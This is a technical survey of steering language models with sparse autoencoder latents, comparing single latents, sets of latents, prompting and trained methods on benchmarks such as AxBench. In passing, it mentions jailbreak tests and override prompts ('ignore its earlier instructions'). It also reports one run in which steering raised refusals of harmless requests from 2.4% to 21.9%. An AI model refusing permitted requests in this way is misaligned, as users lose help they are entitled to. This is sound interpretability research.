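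*Absorption* is harder to notice. One latent seemed to fire on words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead, and its decoder direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. That component was about a fifth as large as in the first latent, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first latent does when it fires.

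Chanin and colleagues then asked the model for the word's first letter. Ablating the "short" latent affected the answer far more than ablating any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent's direction, ablating that latent no longer had a significant effect.

The training loss explains why this happens. Let $\mathbf{p}$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{c}$ the direction for "short", perpendicular and both of length 1. The activation on "short" contains $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$. An SAE can rebuild it exactly with two latents, or with a single latent whose direction is $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$. The sparsity penalties are

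$$\lambda\left(\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert+\lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert\right) = 2\lambda \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda\lVert\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}\rVert = \sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$$

Training favours the single latent because it incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. A Top-K SAE has no sparsity penalty, but the single latent takes up one of its K places instead of two. In Chanin and colleagues' experiment with artificial data, an SAE recovered four independent features perfectly. When they made one feature occur only alongside a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and it was more common in larger and sparser ones.

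Absorption should cause more trouble for suppression than for amplification. In the artificial example, the general latent's decoder direction was still correct, so adding it to the activations should have the intended effect. But ablating the latent does nothing on the word "short", because it is already inactive there, and the model still has the information about the first letter. If the concept were deception instead of a first letter, the cases where the latent fails to activate might be the ones that matter most. Chanin and colleagues studied only spelling and didn't test steering, so the size of the problem for other concepts is unknown.

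### Latents that depend on the training run

Two SAEs can learn different latents from the same data if their weights start from different random values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on part of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the latents were shared between runs. Top-K SAEs varied more between runs than SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty.

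In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 smaller SAEs on GPT-2. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most of the variation came from a group of latents that almost never reappeared. These latents had little effect on the model's predictions, and their labels more often described surface patterns such as parts of words. But as a group, they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Each SAE seems to have learned different directions within that region, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. This makes any one of these latents a poor choice for steering, even if the region as a whole has a consistent meaning.

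This variation between training runs may be linked to poor steering. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) added a penalty on large weights when training Top-K SAEs on Pythia-70M. Under a strict definition, the share of latents common to three runs rose from under 2% to about 35%. In one pair of SAEs, steering moved the text toward the labelled concept in 13.0% of attempts for the SAE trained with the penalty and 6.3% for the one trained without it.

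The improvement is less impressive than it looks. The penalty left only about 1,700 usable latents out of 16,384, and Jedryszek and Crook obtained valid labels for only 185 of the 300 they sampled. They left out the other 115, whereas all 300 latents from the ordinary SAE had valid labels. If those 115 had all failed, the success rate would have been 8.0%. They also suspect that training a smaller SAE would have much the same benefit.

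### Broken text that passes the checks

Most steering experiments produce too much text to read, so researchers check automatically whether it is still coherent. A typical check is the loop detector Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used, which flags text that has fewer than 20 characters, repeats one word at least six times in a row, or repeats one character at least 21 times. It misses text that keeps repeating "I ponder on the nature of self-examination", because no word appears twice in a row.

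This can hide nearly total failure. With the "AI self-disclaimer" latent at 500, the detector flagged none of Qwen's eight outputs, although only one was intact. Amplifying the three latents together on the practical prompts reduced vocabulary diversity to 0.35 and left no output intact, but the detector again flagged none. Such text could count as a success in a jailbreak test, because a model that only repeats itself can't give harmful instructions.

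Another common check measures the probability that the unsteered model assigns to the steered text, assuming that broken text will score low. This catches some failures, including the recipes with invented codes, but it can miss repetition, which is easy to predict. The latent that the automatic search wrongly flagged produced only a few words, repeated and separated by commas, yet this text was almost as predictable as normal text. The contemplative voice was far less predictable, so a likelihood filter would keep the worthless repetition and reject the more interesting change.

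Vocabulary diversity can reveal recycled phrases, but it can miss loops. One set of unrelated latents had a diversity of 1.17, higher than normal text, even though the loop detector flagged 54% of its outputs. Shorter texts also tend to score higher because they have less room to repeat words. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen didn't check their threshold for intact text against human ratings, so it can flag samples to read but can't replace reading them.

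### Testing a claim about one latent

Lamsiyah and colleagues count a few selected examples as weak evidence that a latent can control a behaviour. They ask for comparisons with other methods and for tests of robustness and side effects. For a single latent, the failures above suggest these tests:

1. Steer at several positive and negative strengths, and check whether the label still describes the effect at each one.
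2. Repeat the experiment with random directions and unrelated latents, using edits of the same length.
3. At the strength that produces the behaviour, test general knowledge, mathematics and responses to harmless requests.
4. Check for loops and loss of vocabulary, then read a random sample of the outputs.
5. If suppressing the latent does nothing, look for examples of the concept on which it is silent, and try ablating related latents with it.
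6. Train a second SAE from a different random start, find the closest latent, and steer with that one too.
7. Try to get the same behaviour with a prompt.

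## Can well-chosen single latents compete with prompting and trained steering methods?

A short prompt is usually the easiest way to change what a model writes, so prompting is the baseline for any steering method. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and several ways of editing activations on the same sets of concepts. Steering with single latents scored less than a fifth as high as prompting. Two later studies chose their latents more carefully and got much higher scores, though still below prompting. Part of that improvement came from changing which concepts were tested and how the scores were averaged.

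### How AxBench scores steered text

AxBench takes its concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for latents in the Gemma 2 models, so each concept comes with a latent that is supposed to represent it. There are 500 concepts for each layer tested. The steered model answers ordinary instructions, and GPT-4o-mini rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for whether the concept appears ($C$), whether the answer relates to the instruction ($I$) and whether it is fluent ($F$). The total is the harmonic mean:

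$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

If any rating is zero, the overall score is zero. When Jørgensen and Hansen amplified a latent for China and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model recommended the Forbidden City. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0, although the ordinary average is 1. With a latent for alcohol amplified, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised drinking responsibly. It received 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, and the harmonic mean of these ratings is $3/(0.5+0.5+1) = 1.5$.

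An answer's total can only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, so a method that averages 0.191 must have scored zero on at least 80.9% of its answers.

The table gives the results for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | How it steers | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A second model writes a prompt that asks for the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | Trains an edit to a small subspace of the activations | 0.777 | 0.764 |
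| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to detect and steer the concept | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | Trains small additions to the model's weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| DiffMean | Adds the difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | Uses the latent that has the concept as its label | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE-A | Uses the latent that best detects the concept in labelled texts | 0.186 | 0.143 |

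The comparison between prompting and steering with SAE latents depends on the quality of the labels, because the judge looks for whatever the label names. If a label describes its latent badly, a prompt containing the label can still work, but steering with the latent can't.

To get round this problem, Wu, Arora and colleagues also tested SAE-A, which uses the latent with the highest AUROC on labelled examples of each concept, whatever its Neuronpedia label. SAE-A did no better, so wrong labels are probably not the whole explanation, unless the SAE had no suitable latent for many of the concepts. A latent can also detect a concept well without promoting it.

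### Did filtering double or triple the score?

Arad and colleagues reran the benchmark without the latents that had low output scores. A latent's output score measures how much amplifying it promotes its own logit-lens words. They report that dropping these latents improved steering two- to threefold. The table gives their results for different thresholds.

| Latents kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
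| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| At least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| At least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| At least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

At layers 20 and 31, the best scores are 2.9 and 3.4 times the original SAE scores of 0.191 and 0.140. But Arad and colleagues' scores without a filter were already 1.5 and 2.8 times the original scores. Filtering raised them by a further factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31, so most of the claimed improvement at layer 31 was present without filtering.

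Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores were higher because they sampled different instructions or because ratings from a judge model are unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The order of averaging is another likely reason. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each answer and then averages across answers, whereas Arad and colleagues first averaged each rating over a concept's five test answers and then took the harmonic mean.

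Suppose a latent produces two fluent answers. One follows the instruction but ignores the concept ($C=0$, $I=2$, $F=2$), and the other does the reverse ($C=2$, $I=0$, $F=2$). Under AxBench's method both totals are zero, so the average is zero. Averaging the ratings first gives $C=1$, $I=1$ and $F=2$, and a score of

$$\frac{3}{1+1+0.5} = 1.2$$

For the same ratings, Arad and colleagues' order of calculation can never give a lower score than AxBench's, and it gives a much higher one when a latent works only some of the time. Comparing 0.546 with LoRA's 0.602 is therefore misleading, because Wu, Arora and colleagues calculated LoRA's score using AxBench's stricter order. However, Arad and colleagues may have put their latents at a disadvantage by choosing each steering strength based on counts of logit-lens words and how predictable the text was, rather than on the judge's ratings.

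Filtering also removes concepts from the latents' average, while the scores for prompting and the trained methods still cover all the concepts. At layer 20, the latents that passed the strictest threshold averaged 0.546, compared with 0.293 for all latents. Even if every dropped latent had scored zero, at most 54% could have passed, so the filter removed at least 46% of the concepts. At layer 31 it removed at least 18%. The remaining concepts may be easier for every method, for example if latents with high output scores tend to stand for simple words.

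The filter doesn't find a better latent for any concept, so someone who needs all 500 would learn only which attempts are likely to fail. It takes fairly little compute, at about six seconds per latent on one graphics processor, or a little over a day for an SAE with 16,000 latents.

Arad and colleagues write that their filtered latents reached 90.7% of the best method's performance at layer 20. That figure matches a comparison with LoRA, but the latents reached 87% of ReFT-r1's score and 70% of LoReFT's.

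### Labels from Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen started with the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They ran posts from 11 of the forums, including law, cooking and physics, through Gemma-2-9B and looked for latents whose activity matched the tags.

For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a latent fires. The latent "predicts" a tag if this share exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and they tried thresholds from 5% to 95%. They scored the predictions with calibrated F1. If a latent predicts the tag on a share $t$ of the posts that have it and a share $f$ of those that don't, the score is

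$$F_1^{c} = \max_{\tau}\;\frac{2t}{2t + \dfrac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0}\,f + (1-t)}$$

Ordinary F1 depends on how common a tag is, so scores for different tags aren't comparable. Calibrated F1 replaces each tag's real frequency with the same fixed value, $\pi_0$. Jørgensen and Hansen set $\pi_0$ to 0.001, which multiplies the false positive rate by 999.

This strongly favours selective latents. With classes of equal size, ordinary F1 ranks a latent that fires on 60% of one class and 32% of the other above one that fires on 30% and 2%. With $\pi_0 = 0.001$, their scores are 0.004 and 0.028, so the order reverses. Mutual information also ranks the second latent higher, so selecting by it might have given many of the same latents, but neither Jørgensen and Hansen nor Arad and colleagues tried it.

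The low value of $\pi_0$ also suits the way people use tags. A post about applying for a PhD may mention Europe without being tagged "Europe", so a latent for Europe that fires a few times would count as a false positive. The heavy penalty on false positives raises the threshold, so the latent predicts the tag only when the subject comes up repeatedly.

Jørgensen and Hansen ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, dropped latents with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. They steered with each latent at 20 strengths on 20 instructions, using some of the instructions to choose the strength and the rest to measure the score. AxBench also chose a strength for each concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen write that it used one strength for all latents. The difference is that they based the choice on 15 answers, while AxBench based it on five.

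On several forums, the chosen latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. They remained below prompting. As a control, Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random latents, using the latents' Neuronpedia labels, and these scored about as low as the SAE had in AxBench. A more lenient evaluation therefore can't be the main reason the chosen latents scored higher, though it might be in Arad and colleagues' rerun.

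Prompting also scored clearly higher with the tags than with Neuronpedia labels. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that this is because the model understands simple labels better. The chosen latents came close to prompting on the concept rating alone, so most of the remaining gap in the total score must come from fluency and following the instruction. This fits Jørgensen and Hansen's description of steering with latents as "controlled damage", since strong edits harm a model's other abilities.

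### Latents that both detect and steer

Most surprisingly, latents chosen without the output score steered only slightly worse, even though nothing else in the selection measures a latent's effect on the model's text. They also steered better than random latents when both groups kept their Neuronpedia labels, so the method had found latents that were easier to steer with, as well as better labels for them.

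This counts against a simple division of latents into those that detect a concept and those that cause it to appear in the output. It is consistent with Guo and colleagues' proof that records of when a latent fires can't guarantee its effect, because the two could still be related. But it fits badly with Arad and colleagues' finding that few latents are good at both detecting and causing. One of the layers Jørgensen and Hansen used was layer 17 of 42, which is in the first half of the network, where Arad and colleagues found output scores close to zero.

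The explanation may be the kind of latent each study examined. To match a tag, a latent has to fire on more than 5% of a post's tokens, which tends to exclude latents for a single word, such as "primary". A latent that stays active throughout a post about baseball may represent the subject of the text, which helps to predict many of the words that follow. Amplifying such a latent could then make the model write about baseball. Nobody has tested this directly, but one could compare latents with the same calibrated F1 and different firing frequencies.

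Some of Jørgensen and Hansen's design choices mattered less than they expected. SAEs with many active latents per token steered about as well as very sparse ones, unlike in Wang and colleagues' comparison of 90 SAEs. Ordinary F1 also seemed to work once each tag had at least 50 posts. The results were sensitive to $\pi_0$ and the minimum number of posts, which they adjusted by hand using steering results for layer 32 on seven of the forums. They did not tune on layer 17 or the other four forums, so those results are more trustworthy.

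The method worked poorly for steering a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the SAEs available for it, and Jørgensen and Hansen don't know why.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also made mistakes that lowered the scores. When steered with a latent for ornithology, the model wrote that Walt Disney began life as "a rather plain, mousey-looking bird" and grew up among finches and sparrows. The judge gave this 0 for the concept, perhaps because it took "ornithology" to mean only the study of birds. It also gave 0 when a latent for Spain made the model write a code comment in Spanish. In a small trial, Danish students tended to rate some answers higher than the judge did, but Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear evidence that the judge is biased towards one steering method over another.

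### Is the SAE still unsupervised?

Unlike ReFT-r1 and DiffMean, SAEs don't need labels. Jørgensen and Hansen's pipeline gives up much of this advantage because it uses tagged posts to choose the latent and a judge's ratings to choose the steering strength. Arad and colleagues' filter keeps more of it, since computing an output score requires only the model and the latent.

Trained methods don't need many more labels than this. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 72 pairs of texts per concept for most of its trained methods. Someone with at least 50 posts for every tag, and thousands without it, could use the same posts to calculate a DiffMean direction or train ReFT-r1. Jørgensen and Hansen didn't compare their SAE latents with either method, so it is unclear whether the SAE contributed anything that the labels could not have provided directly. Lamsiyah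 and colleagues recommend comparing SAEs with directions taken straight from the activations, using the same labels and the same amount of tuning.

SAE-A also used labelled data, yet it scored no better than the ordinary SAE. Its concepts were fixed in advance, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen searched every pair of tag and latent in an SAE with 131,000 latents and tested only the 50 best matches. Their results show that some latents steer well and that labelled text can identify them. A user who already has a concept in mind may find that none of those latents represents it.

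Searching for a latent still has the advantage of giving stronger evidence than training a direction about what the model already represents. The SAE learned its directions without the tag "baseball", so a latent that both matches the tag and makes the model write about baseball is evidence that the model already represented the topic. A direction trained to produce text about baseball would be weaker evidence, because the training might have found some other way to produce the same words. This matters more to researchers than to someone who only wants text about baseball.

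### Trained methods have moved ahead

Matching AxBench's LoRA score is also less impressive than it seemed, because the LoRA baseline seems to have been poorly tuned. It scored slightly lower on Gemma-2-9B than on Gemma-2-2B, while prompting improved greatly with model size. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a score of 0.914 on Gemma-2-2B for LoRA with a better learning rate, compared with 0.641 in AxBench. The two evaluations differ in other ways, and the result is for the smaller model, but a well-tuned LoRA would probably also beat the latents on Gemma-2-9B.

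Some newer methods train on many concepts at once. In *HyperSteer* (2025), a second network produces a steering vector from a description of the concept. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents FLAS, which replaces the single fixed vector with three smaller steps. At each step, a trained network computes the direction from the concept's description and the current activations. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS, which instead trains a separate intervention for each concept to make the model prefer answers that contain it.

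The table gives scores that Jin and colleagues collected for layer 20. "New" concepts were not in the training data for HyperSteer or FLAS.

| Method | 2B, familiar concepts | 2B, new concepts | 9B, familiar concepts | 9B, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| RePS | 0.606 | – | 0.892 | – |
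| SAE | 0.151 | – | 0.191 | – |

FLAS was the first trained steering method to beat prompting consistently on AxBench, and it used the same steering strength for every concept. Its lead on new concepts was large for the smaller model but only 0.022 for the larger one. It needed about 16,000 training concepts and, for the larger model, 255 million trainable weights. With 1,900 to 5,500 training concepts, it only matched prompting on the smaller model.

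However, AxBench measures few side effects. Yang and colleagues tested 23 steering methods on its concepts and added tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. Several methods, including FLAS, made the concept appear more often than prompting did, but on both Gemma 2 models, every activation-based method that did so also caused more side effects overall.

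The two SAE methods did poorly again. Yang and colleagues' detailed table for Gemma-2-2B leaves out any method whose overall score rose by less than 0.1, and neither SAE method is in it. They calculated this score using one strength for all the concepts, which puts latents at a disadvantage if their best strengths vary widely.

### Is prompting a fair rival?

Jørgensen and Hansen find the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. But a user who wants a certain kind of text has no reason not to use that ability. The objection is stronger when the purpose is to study the model, because steering with a latent can confirm its label by making the concept appear, even if a prompt would have produced better text.

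*AxBench*'s task also suits prompting, because it is easy to ask a model in words to mention a named concept while answering a question. *AxBench* uses a second model to write a prompt for each concept. On Gemma-2-2B, Yang and colleagues compared such prompts with a fixed instruction that inserts the concept's name, and the written prompts did better on both concept and relevance. They raised the concept rating by 0.96 points and reduced the relevance of answers by 0.11, while the fixed instruction raised the concept rating by 0.77 and reduced relevance by 0.30. Even so, the fixed instruction had a larger effect on the concept rating than the SAE methods could have had on the total score.

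AxBench's concepts should, if anything, help the SAE, since they come from the SAE's own latents. But *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticizes them as often too fine-grained and not organized by subject or level of detail. It also criticizes AxBench for sampling its instructions instead of designing them to test particular concepts. Results on these concepts may not carry over to broad behaviours such as politeness or caution, which users might most want to steer.

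Prompting is weaker when someone tries to undo it. In Wu, Yu and colleagues' tests of suppressing a concept, RePS withstood jailbreaks that defeated prompts. A user can tell a model to ignore its earlier instructions, but this doesn't remove an edit to its activations. Steering with a single latent should in principle have the same advantage. However, RePS trains its interventions to suppress concepts, and a latent that covers only part of a concept might still leave the model able to write about the rest.

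## Does steering with sets of latents work better than steering with one?

In the few direct comparisons, sets of latents have usually steered better than single latents, but they don't reliably beat a plain difference of means, which needs no SAE. A set is also harder to understand than a single labelled latent, because a statistical method may choose dozens of latents whose labels have little to do with the goal.

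### Why a set might help

An SAE often divides a concept among several latents, so a single latent may cover only part of it. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) wanted Gemma-2-9B to write about London, but no latent in their SAE fired only on London. They combined one latent for large cities, one for cities in general and one for the United Kingdom.

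Using a set can also make side effects smaller relative to the wanted effect. Suppose each latent's decoder direction is the sum of the same wanted part and a different unwanted part, all of length 1, and the unwanted parts are perpendicular to each other. Adding 25 such latents gives a wanted part of length 25 and an unwanted part of length $\sqrt{25}=5$. But if the latents share a side effect, it grows as fast as the wanted part. Wu and colleagues averaged 141 safety latents, which keeps whatever they have in common, wanted or not. Some methods also subtract latents to cancel a particular side effect.

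### DESSIRT: from firing rates to an edit

Morise's DESSIRT (Divergence from Empirical SAE Statistics via Information Theory) is the clearest use of mutual information to design an edit. It starts from two collections of text, one representing the model's normal output and the other showing the desired behaviour. Latent $i$ fires at rate $p_i$ on the first and $a_i$ on the second. The average of the two rates is $m_i$, and $j_i$ is the mutual information between whether the latent fires and which collection the text came from.

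The sum $J$ of $j_i$ over all latents measures how far the model is from the target. The aim is to find an edit that makes $J$ small.

DESSIRT predicts the effect of an edit without generating any text. Adding a vector $\mathbf{v}$ to the residual stream changes the input to latent $i$ by $\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}$, where $\mathbf{w}_i$ is its encoder direction. Morise replaces the latent's on-off threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve, so that for a small edit the firing rate changes by about

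$$\Delta p_i \approx \beta\,p_i(1-p_i)\,\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}$$

The unknown constant $\beta$ sets how steep the curve is. A latent that fires half the time is the most sensitive to a push, and one that never fires doesn't respond at all. Multiplying $\Delta p_i$ by the slope of $j_i$ gives the change in the divergence:

$$\Delta j_i \approx \tfrac12\left[\log_2\frac{1-m_i}{m_i} - \log_2\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}\right]\Delta p_i$$

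This doesn't rank latents in the same order as mutual information. A latent that fires on 2% of normal text and 30% of target text has 0.123 bits of mutual information, and one that fires on 32% and 60% has 0.058 bits. But a small push lowers the divergence by 0.032 times the size of the push for the first latent and 0.093 times for the second. The second latent has about half the mutual information but gets almost three times the weight, because its firing rate is easier to change.

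The edit itself is a weighted sum of decoder directions, $\mathbf{v}=\sum_j z_j\mathbf{d}_j$. Substituting this and keeping terms up to second order gives

$$J(\mathbf{z}) \approx J(0) + \sum_j t_j z_j + \tfrac12\sum_{j,k} Q_{jk}\,z_j z_k$$

Here $t_j$ is the initial slope of $J$ when the edit adds latent $j$'s decoder direction, counting the effect on every latent in the SAE. The matrix $Q$ describes how the benefit levels off and how latents duplicate one another. A latent that fires equally often on both collections can still be useful if its decoder direction changes other latents' activations in the right direction. In a safety experiment, DESSIRT's top choices were not concentrated among the latents that most strongly favoured one collection.

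Searching all sets would take too long, so DESSIRT adds one latent at a time. For each candidate, it computes the slope that remains after accounting for the latents already chosen, $e_j = t_j + \sum_{k} Q_{jk}z_k$, and the curvature $q_j$ once their weights have readjusted. It then adds the candidate with the largest expected reduction, $e_j^2/(2q_j)$.

For example, suppose three latents have slopes of −4, −3 and −1, and each has a curvature of 2. Separately, they would reduce the divergence by 4, 2.25 and 0.25, so DESSIRT selects the first and gives it a weight of 2. If the second largely duplicates the first, with $Q_{12}=1.6$, its remaining slope is $-3+1.6\times2=0.2$ and its curvature is 0.72, so adding it would now reduce the divergence by only 0.03. If the third doesn't overlap with the first, adding it would still reduce the divergence by 0.25, so DESSIRT adds it next, whereas ranking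 the latents separately would have added the second.

A very small curvature can give a latent a huge weight, and a negative curvature leaves the formula with no minimum. DESSIRT therefore computes a second divergence in the same way, from a reference collection such as ordinary text, and rejects any candidate for which this divergence exceeds a limit. The limit applies to each new latent rather than the finished vector, so raising it didn't always make steering stronger. The formula also can't set the final strength because $\beta$ is unknown, so Morise tried a range of values.

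### What the derivation assumes

Adding up the scores treats latents as independent pieces of evidence. If two latents always fire together, their shared evidence is counted twice, and the sum over 65,536 latents can far exceed the one bit needed to tell two collections apart. The formula for $\Delta p_i$ also treats each latent's response to the edit as separate. But Morise's SAE for Llama is a Top-K SAE with 256 latents active, so when one latent starts firing, another has to stop. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) point out this constraint in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, and their experiments cast doubt on independence more generally. When they placed adjectives before a noun, as in "yellow shovel", some latents that fired on the noun alone stopped firing.

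Morise also assumes that average firing rates stay roughly constant while the model generates text. This lets DESSIRT use rates measured on finished texts, but repeated edits could gradually move the model into contexts those texts don't cover.

Finally, DESSIRT predicts the new firing rates by passing the edit back through the same SAE, which leaves out every later layer. Guo and colleagues' argument implies that this calculation can't guarantee any particular effect on the output. Morise tested whether the effect persists through later layers by editing one token at layer 16 and measuring the divergence at four later layers, each with its own SAE. As the strength increased, the divergence fell and then rose again, and the best strength was similar at every layer. The effect did persist in this case, but little of it carried over to the next token, so the edit has to be repeated at each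 step.

### Seven kinds of question

In the main test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote one question about a debate topic. The prompt didn't specify the kind of question, and steering had to make the model ask about one of seven things: criteria, causes, scope, consequences, implementation, evidence or alternatives. DeepSeek 3.2 wrote 16,000 example questions of each kind, and a judge model, Qwen3.6-27B, removed those that it assigned to another kind. The same judge later classified the steered questions on 200 new samples. It also rated their fluency and format from 0 to 5, with 5 for a single, short, natural question. The reference collection for the budget contained questions of all seven kinds, so in this test the budget limited drift from question-writing rather than from ordinary text.

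At the best steering strengths, more than 90% of the questions were of the intended kind for four of the seven kinds, compared with about 70% for criteria and causes and 60% for scope. DESSIRT beat a rival method, SDCV, on every kind except scope. SDCV is a difference of means that gives extra weight to the latents whose average activation differs most between the collections, relative to its variance.

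The results depend on how much loss of quality is acceptable. In Morise's graphs, an average quality rating above 4.0 counts as adequate. With a minimum of 4.5, evidence fell to 85% and alternatives to 89.5%, so at most two kinds stayed above 90%. Causes fell to 44%, compared with 85.5% for a prompt.

On Gemma-2-9B, DESSIRT used 100 latents from a public SAE, and steered outputs had to have an average quality score of at least 4.9. The table shows the percentage of questions that were the intended kind when steering at layer 31.

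| Method | Criteria | Causes | Scope | Consequences | Implementation | Evidence | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DESSIRT | 80.0 | 100 | 92.5 | 96.0 | 100 | 99.5 | 94.0 |
| SDCV | 78.0 | 94.0 | 59.5 | 94.5 | 97.5 | 99.5 | 95.5 |
| Prompt | 97.5 | 94.0 | 25.5 | 100 | 75.0 | 91.0 | 91.0 |

DESSIRT beat the prompt on five of the seven kinds, but scope accounts for much of its lead. Excluding scope, the averages are 95% for DESSIRT, 93% for SDCV and 91% for the prompt. Each DESSIRT score is the best of up to 34 combinations of strength and budget, chosen on the same samples that produced the score. SDCV has no budget to adjust, so each of its scores is the best of at most 17 settings.

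The prompt baseline instructed Gemma to ask the intended kind of question, but Morise doesn't give the wording, which may matter a great deal for scope questions. When DeepSeek wrote the example questions, it was explicitly told to ask what a topic includes or how far something applies, and the judge accepted 64% of the resulting questions. DeepSeek is a much larger model than Gemma, but a clearer prompt might still have raised Gemma's 25.5%. Morise also didn't test steering with a single latent, so the experiment can't show that a set was necessary.

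### Other ways to build the edit

To develop their steering method, SAE-TS, Chalnev and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B with 50,000 different decoder directions, had it write text each time, and recorded how the average activations of 16,384 latents changed in that text. They fitted a linear function that predicts these changes from the steering vector. To promote a concept, they take the direction with the largest predicted effect on the concept's latent, then subtract a correction for changes that occur regardless of the steering vector.

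Measuring the effects of steering can reveal some that a label would miss. One latent fires on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", but steering with it made the model write years. Guo and colleagues' objection is weaker here, because the data include the results of interventions. Each score is a topic rating multiplied by a coherence rating, averaged over nine topics at the best steering strength for each. On Gemma-2-2B, the average was 0.13 for a single latent, 0.22 for a difference of means and 0.36 for SAE-TS. On Gemma-2-9B, the averages were 0.22, 0.25 and 0.34, and the difference of means beat SAE-TS on four topics. For London, the mixture of three latents scored 0.11 and SAE-TS scored 0.31.

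Another approach is to train the weights given to the latents in a set. He, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SAE-SSV*, rank latents by how much their average activations differ between two classes of text, relative to the variation within each class. They keep 128, narrow them down with linear classifiers, and train a steering vector that can use only the remaining latents. On Llama-3.1-8B, this vector changed the sentiment of the text from negative to positive in 63.2% of cases, compared with 45.6% for a difference-of-means vector. Without the training step, the success rate was 13.7%, barely above the unsteered model's 12.3%, so most of the benefit came from training rather than from selecting the latents.

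*Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter selection rule on pairs of opposite prompts. The method amplifies latents that fire only on the desired side and switches off those that fire only on the other. A single firing on the opposite side disqualifies a latent, so the set may shrink as the number of pairs grows. On Gemma-2-2B, this raised refusals of harmful requests from 94% to 100%, but steering with a difference of means reached 99%. The sparse method damaged grammar less, with 0.95 errors per hundred words or word pieces, compared with 1.18 for the difference of means and 0.78 without steering.

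In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (August 2026) tried to recover the pieces of split concepts. Their method starts with the latents that score highest on a statistic, then adds others with similar decoder directions, giving more weight to the more similar ones. Across two models, three tasks and four statistics, this raised success rates by 1.4 percentage points on average. As they increased the number of latents from 100 to 1,500, success usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell.

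### One latent, a set or a difference of means

Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) provide the most direct comparison in *CorrSteer*. They choose the latents whose activations while the model writes its answer correlate most strongly with the answer being correct. Each latent's steering strength is its average activation on correct answers. One version uses the single best latent in the model, another uses the best latent in each layer, and a third keeps only the per-layer latents that improve results on separate validation data. The table gives each version's average scores for Gemma-2-2B on general knowledge (MMLU), on questions about social groups that the accompanying text doesn't give enough information to answer (BBQ), and on refusing harmful requests (HarmBench).

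| Edit | MMLU | BBQ, ambiguous | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2 | 59.5 | 46.6 |
| One latent | 53.0 | 62.4 | 46.6 |
| One latent per layer | 55.5 | 62.1 | 73.8 |
| One per layer, pruned | 54.7 | 66.0 | 66.1 |
| Set chosen by mutual information | 55.0 | 64.8 | 65.4 |
| Difference of means | 55.1 | 62.4 | 43.1 |

Steering with one latent per layer beat steering with a single latent on six of the eight tests in the full study. The gain on HarmBench was large, but the results there are noisy because the test had only 108 samples. On school mathematics, one latent per layer did worse, scoring 40.3% compared with 53.6% for a single latent and 54.4% without steering. Using one latent per layer also changes the model at 25 layers instead of one, and Cho and colleagues didn't match the total size of the edits, so some of the gain may come from a larger total edit.

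As a control, Cho and colleagues steered with random latents, and MMLU accuracy fell to 6.3%. They call this comparable to chance, but guessing among four options would give 25%, so the random edits had probably stopped the model from answering in the required form. This shows that the choice of latents matters for an edit of that strength, but random latents are a weak baseline. In one run, the improvement in refusals also came with a rise in refusals of harmless requests, from 2.4% to 21.9%.

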